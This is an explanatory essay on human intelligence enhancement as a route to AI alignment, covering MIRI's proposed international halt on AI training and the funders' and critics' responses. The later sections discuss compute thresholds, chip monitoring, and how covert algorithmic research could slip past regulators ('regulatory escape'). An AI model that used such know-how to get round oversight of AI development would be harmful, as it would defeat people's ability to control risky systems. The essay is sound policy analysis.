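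tsvibt would welcome a faster method than embryo selection but, as he told one reader, "I just don't see a way that seems likely to work." Geneticists can learn which variants matter by studying people who already carry them. A scientist with a new treatment for adult brains has no such records. One idea is to loosen the nets of protein that hold mature brain connections in place, which might make an adult learn more like a child. It might also scramble the person's mind, and a chimpanzee that became better at fishing for termites would hardly show that the treatment helps with mathematics. Each serious test would need human volunteers and months or years of observation, so a method for adults could easily take decades to develop.

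### What funders and critics answered

At least one funder thinks it is not too late to try human enhancement. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, opened a grant round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The round had $2 million to $4 million to give, about a tenth of what the fund expected to distribute in all its rounds that year. The fund planned to announce its recommendations by the end of November.

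The fund describes enhancement, especially of intelligence, as an alternative path for people "to keep pace with AI". Bostrom rejected this hope in 2014, and Yudkowsky and Soares still reject it. TsviBT, one of the people recommending grants in the round, instead wants to produce many people able to solve very hard problems. He is not very interested in projects whose best plausible result is a small increase in ability.

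His proposal to effective altruists had a mixed reception. One commenter thought enhancement might deserve some money as a hedge in case AI takes longer than expected, but didn't see it as a top cause. They suggested making AI safe first and then using it to develop enhancement. Another pointed out that a charity working to remove lead could raise IQ for less than a dollar a point. tsvibt called that fantastic if true, but replied that nobody can remove the same lead twice, and that humanity most needs more *extremely* able people.

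The harshest critic argued that reopening discussions of anything like eugenics would damage the movement's reputation, drive people away and undermine its work in poor countries. tsvibt answered that parents could choose to use the technology without pressure, and that he opposes coercion and racism. Damage to its reputation would do real harm to a movement that depends on trust in its health work, and the harm would be no smaller if AI took a long time to arrive.

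tsvibt was also asked whether an extra dollar would do more for enhancement than for alignment research. He said yes, and would spend it either on enhancement or on supporting a global ban on AGI research. He called this a controversial opinion. It rests largely on his pessimism about alignment, which he spent about a decade studying, much of it at MIRI. Someone who thinks ordinary researchers are making good progress on alignment should give the dollar to them, because their work can help in the 2030s.

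### Halting AI while people become abler

According to a footnote in *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, think humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its present level of ability. They think people should enhance themselves first, then leave alignment to the more capable people who result. The update's main policy goal is an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, which would in effect give people time to do this before such AI arrives.

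Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic about ordinary researchers than many of his critics realise. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* quotes him as saying he no longer believes present-day civilisation would solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it can't tell real progress from bogus progress. Wei Dai replied that if this is right, policymakers can't tell that Yudkowsky is right either. If enhanced people later announced that they had solved alignment, governments run mostly by unenhanced people could have the same difficulty deciding whether to believe them.

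Soares prefers enhancement partly because regulators would find it hard to know when AI research had become safe enough to resume, but much easier to tell when enhancement had succeeded. *If Anyone Builds It* adds, in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, that people come "pre-aligned" in ways machines do not, since they share basic motives and can usually follow one another's reasoning. Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 partly on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality, but soon decided this was completely wrong for machines. His present plan relies on a weaker assumption, that a more intelligent human would still be recognisably human.

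The footnote's example of enhancement is uploading (whole brain emulation), which is not biological. One commenter on the update worried that even the nicest human, made superintelligent and left running for millions of subjective years, might accidentally destroy everyone else. TsviBT is also sceptical of funding brain emulation, mainly because of the danger. The argument that people are pre-aligned is most convincing for enhanced people who still have ordinary bodies and grow up among other people.

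Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, drafted an agreement to impose the halt. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any AI training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so training another model like it would be illegal. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a leading AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

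They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) nevertheless finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every course it considers except building an "off switch" for AI and then halting.

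A halt would have to last for decades for enhancement to help. The first people with very large genetic gains would probably start research no earlier than 2065. If the halt began in 2028, they would start 37 years into it, and if they then needed 15 years to solve alignment, it would have to last until 2080. That could fit within the draft agreement, which allows for a halt of "potentially decades". An arms agreement can survive for half a century, as the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons has been in force since 1970, but several countries have acquired the bomb since then.

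Shorter slowdowns would not give enhanced children enough time to become researchers. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a plan for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. A child conceived on the first day of that decade would be nine at the end of it. The plan might still give existing researchers valuable time.

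In a comment on *New Report*, the LessWrong post announcing the agreement, one critic complained that MIRI lacks a good exit plan, because its halt would greatly slow safety research on present kinds of AI. The same critic was sympathetic to pausing until people had enhanced themselves. For those who accept the footnote, enhancement is the exit plan, so the value of the halt depends on how likely enhancement is to work.

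### Could AI speed up the biology?

AI might shorten the wait by helping biologists, but the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is suggestive but thin. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Even if Anthropic's account is right, the discovery falls far short of making a working human egg in a dish.

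Suppose AI solved the remaining laboratory problems quickly enough for the first children with very large gains in intelligence to be conceived in 2030 instead of 2040. They would start research in about 2055 instead of 2065. Further help from AI could not bring that date forward by much, because nearly all of the remaining wait would be childhood and education. Unless AI development were halted, the same AI would also be speeding up AI research, so enhancement would probably arrive at an earlier date but later relative to machine AI.

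If AI development were halted, biologists could keep using existing AI, since the draft agreement preserves access to current systems. A later halt would therefore leave them with better tools, but each further model would carry some risk of being the one that people could not control. A commenter on MIRI's update asked where the best place to stop would be, given that models built just before the halt might greatly help research on uploading. The commenter thought it might be possible to push for AI that is superhuman only in neuroscience, but nobody has shown how.

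The same commenter gave a good reason to start the biology before the halt begins. If the halt is limited or fragile, a field that already has trained researchers can use all of it instead of spending the first several years getting started.

### Red research, Blue research and enforcement

A halt to AI development gives enhanced people time to grow up before machine AI arrives, which makes the acceleration claim relevant again. They would have nothing to speed up if the halt worked perfectly, but it would stop some kinds of research better than others.

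In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, tsvibt calls research that scales up proven ideas Red, and research that looks for new ones Blue. At any given moment Red research is more likely to set off an intelligence explosion, but inspectors can detect its data centres by their chips, heat and demand for electricity. Blue research can go on with ordinary computers and conversation. It is hard to detect and even hard for lawyers to define, and in the long run Blue research does more to bring AGI closer.

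Enhancement would probably help Blue research more than Red research. A halt on Red research alone would therefore leave enhanced people free to speed up Blue research, which governments are least able to police.

Scher and colleagues recognise that better algorithms could undermine a limit on computing, so their agreement also restricts some research. Suppose these restrictions work fairly well, but new ideas still halve the computing needed for a given ability every eight years. After about 53 years, the requirement would have fallen a hundredfold, and a training run too small to need approval could match one at the original legal limit. If the halt began in 2028, that would happen around 2081.

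If enhanced people joined in 2065 and made Blue research 1.2 times as fast, the date would move to 2078. If they made it three times as fast, it would move to 2070, ten years before they were due to finish their work on alignment. Nobody knows whether a run of that size would be dangerous, and governments could lower the limit as methods improved. But each reduction would bring cheaper and more common computers under inspection, until the agreement had to cover home computers.

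These numbers also show why the size of the enhancement matters. Modest gains would hardly weaken a halt, but they would also do little for alignment. MIRI's plan needs people enhanced enough to solve a problem no one else has solved, and even a few such people working on AGI in private could do a great deal of harm.

tsvibt also lists reasons why enforcement might not keep up. Voters and officials need time to understand a danger, negotiators need time to agree, and most of them will never be enhanced themselves. Once researchers' ability to evade the rules overtook the regulators' ability to catch them, control could fail quite suddenly. He calls this "regulatory escape" and compares it to tax evasion and pirated films. Highly able people might also be better at hiding what they were doing.

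Enhancement could cause conflict between the countries whose cooperation the halt depends on. A government that defied international pressure by using it might be willing to break the rules on AI too. One reader commented on *New cause area* that he or she expected dictatorships to impose enhancement on their citizens to become more competitive, which might force democracies to follow. tsvibt replied that such governments could already impose embryo screening and, as far as he knew, did not. He conceded that they would have more reason to do so as the technology improved.

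Enhanced people could also help to maintain the halt. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that designing treaties, professional rules and social norms is difficult, and that cleverer people should be better at it. This is most plausible for technical enforcement, such as building chips that can prove what they are being used for without revealing anything else. It is less plausible for Blue research, because even an inspector who understands algorithms perfectly can't see what somebody is doing with a notebook and an ordinary laptop. Governments would have to depend mainly on scientists refusing to do the work and reporting colleagues who do it.
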